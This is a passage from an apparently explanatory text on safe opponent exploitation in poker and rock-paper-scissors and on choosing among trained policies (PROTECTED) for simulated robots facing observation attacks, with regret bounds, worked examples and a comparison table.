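An agent may also have to try unusual moves to learn how its opponent responds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to every policy the agent uses to do this.

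### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A limit on the loss per game still lets the total loss grow. With a limit of 0.15 chips, an opponent could in principle win 150 chips over 1,000 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, limit the total instead. Their agent keeps a budget $k_t$, which starts at 0. In each game, it may use any policy $\pi_t$ that can lose at most $k_t$ compared with the minimax value, and it picks the one that earns most against its model. After the opponent plays $b_t$, the budget becomes

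$$k_{t+1} = k_t + V^{\pi_t,\,b_t} - V^*$$

where $V^{\pi_t,b_t}$ is the agent's average reward against $b_t$. The budget never falls below 0, because the agent can't lose more than $k_t$ in game $t$. Since the budget is also the sum of all gains and losses relative to the minimax value, the agent's expected total is at least what the minimax policy guarantees.

The average has to be taken over the agent's own random choices, so that lucky wins don't count. Suppose an agent plays equal thirds in the first game and, if it wins, risks the 1 it won by playing paper for certain in the second. An opponent that plays scissors in the second game then wins the 1 back. Otherwise the agent stays with equal thirds, which on average recovers nothing after a loss. Its expected total over the two games is therefore −⅓, below the minimax value of 0.

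To build a budget, the agent needs "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even against a minimax policy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has none, since playing each move a third of the time earns 0 against any opponent. The agent in the opening example would therefore never move to paper, however often the opponent played rock. If the opponent could also forfeit a game and did so three times, the agent would have a budget of 3. It could play paper every time until its losses to scissors had used up that budget.

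In poker the opponent's cards often stay hidden, so the agent can't always tell how large a gift was. To keep its guarantee, it can count only the smallest gift consistent with what it saw.

The agent also needs to know a minimax policy in advance. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out that current methods can't compute one for no-limit Texas Hold'em, and they extend the approach to approximate solutions. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) sets a looser standard for such games, requiring only that adapting doesn't make a program easier to exploit than it already was.

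### Starting with a small stake

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method never falls below the minimax value on average, but Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) observe in *Best of Both Worlds* that it doesn't guarantee any particular winnings from a weak opponent. Learning algorithms with low external regret, or with low empirical Nash-value regret as defined by Liu and colleagues, do exploit an opponent that never changes, but they can lose an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ games while learning.

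Müller and colleagues show that an agent can have most of both guarantees if it accepts a small fixed loss. Their agent follows the minimax policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and a learning algorithm such as Exp3 with probability $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ starts at $1/R$, where $R$ is a bound on the learning algorithm's regret. When some fixed policy appears to have beaten the minimax policy by more than $2R$ since the last restart, the agent doubles $\alpha$ and restarts the learning algorithm.

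If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the first stage risks a loss of 1 compared with the minimax policy, and the risk doubles at each later stage. The agent moves on from a stage only once it has gained at least as much as that stage risked. When it reaches the fourth stage, which risks 8, it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Its expected total is therefore never more than 1 below that of the minimax policy, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent's play is oblivious and exploitable, the agent's winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of games.

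This works in rock-paper-scissors even though the opponent gives no gifts, because the agent starts with a stake of 1. But with the constants in the proof and a planned run of 1,000,000 games, the agent would need about 580,000 games against the opponent that favours rock before it stopped using the minimax policy altogether. In a planned run of 10,000,000 games, it would need about 2,000,000.

The agent sees only its own payoffs and doesn't need a model of its opponent, but it needs a minimax policy that gives every action some probability. If the minimax policy never uses certain actions, the agent has to ignore them too and may miss the best way to exploit an opponent.

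Müller and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. Over 1,000 rounds, it did not lose to either the minimax policy or an ordinary learning algorithm. Against an opponent that bluffed with every jack, the minimax policy won nothing extra. The new method played just as cautiously at first, then won almost as fast as the best possible policy.

### Choosing among trained policies

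No one can compute a minimax policy for a walking robot whose observations are under attack. The PROTECTED method from *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small set of policies and lets the agent choose among them after deployment.

A policy is "dominated", and so not worth adding, if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In the earlier example with two corridors, always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 each win in one corridor under attack. Choosing the action with a fair coin adds nothing to these two policies, because picking one of them at random for each episode earns the same on average. Acting on the sensors is worth adding because it wins in both corridors when nobody attacks.

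Training builds up the set as follows:

1. It starts with one policy.
2. It trains a new policy and an attacker together. The new policy learns to earn as much as possible under the attack. The attacker looks for the attack against which the new policy most outperforms the best policy already in the set.
3. It adds the new policy to the set and repeats the process, ideally until a new policy would gain less than some threshold $\delta$ against any attacker.

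The attacker in step 2 looks for conditions that the current set handles badly, rather than trying to do as much damage as possible. These conditions may include weak attacks.

After deployment, the agent uses Exp3 to choose a policy for each episode. With $N$ policies, $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its average regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{K}} + \delta$$

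The first term measures how far the agent falls short of the best single policy in the set, and $\delta$ allows for better policies outside it. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is 20% of the highest possible reward, and reducing it to 1% takes about 320,000 episodes. In the experiments, the agent learned faster and found the best policy for a fixed attacker within 800 episodes.

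A small set of policies isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps, leaves a gap of at least ¼. With 20 steps, $2^H$ is over a million. On four simulated robots, however, three policies were enough to beat earlier defences.

The main comparison used five policies. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack and then under the strongest attack tested, the one from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

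| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,579 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 / 2,896 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the highest score in every column, with and without an attack. The gain is largest on the walker. On the half-cheetah, its lead under attack is small compared with the variation between episodes, and WocaR-PPO scored higher than PROTECTED under a different learned attack (5,365 against 5,089). PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as the strongest earlier methods.

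Liu and colleagues also tested the ant against attackers that switched on and off, at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED's average reward stayed above that of the other methods. These attackers didn't react to the agent's choices, so the test doesn't cover attackers that deliberately bait the agent.

Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Lattimore showing that a designer cannot add their guarantee by naming one robust policy in the set as the safe choice if the agent sees only the reward of the policy it used. The agent has to try a riskier policy to learn whether it is better, and it loses too much reward in those trials to keep its total loss constant. The method works in rock-paper-scissors because the minimax policy already tries every action.

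### What happens after a sudden change

| Method | What the agent must observe | What it must know about the game | Guarantee if the adversary changes suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | Enough of the opponent's actions to build a model | The full rules, or a simplified version it can solve | Loses at most $\varepsilon$ per game on average, relative to the minimax value |
| Safe opponent exploitation | The opponent's actions after each game | The full rules and a minimax policy | Expected total never falls below the minimax value |
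| Müller and colleagues' method | Its own payoffs | A minimax policy | Expected total at most 1 below that of the minimax policy |
| PROTECTED | Its total reward in each episode | Nothing after deployment, but training needs a simulator | Average reward approaches that of the best single policy in the set |

The first guarantee covers each game separately, if the designer has calculated $\varepsilon$ for the game the agent actually plays. It therefore also limits what an attacker can gain by training against the policy while the policy is frozen. The other guarantees cover the whole run and allow heavy losses in a short period. An agent with a budget of 50 from earlier gifts may use a policy that loses every game until the budget runs out.

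PROTECTED can also take a long time to react. Suppose policy A earns 0.2 more reward per episode than policy B during 1,000 quiet episodes, and then an attack begins under which A earns 0.4 less than B. Exp3 compares total rewards, so it keeps favouring A for about 500 more episodes. By then the agent has lost its earlier gain of 200 and has about the same total as if it had always used B. This delay may be acceptable for an automated bidder, but not for a robot that could break in a single fall.
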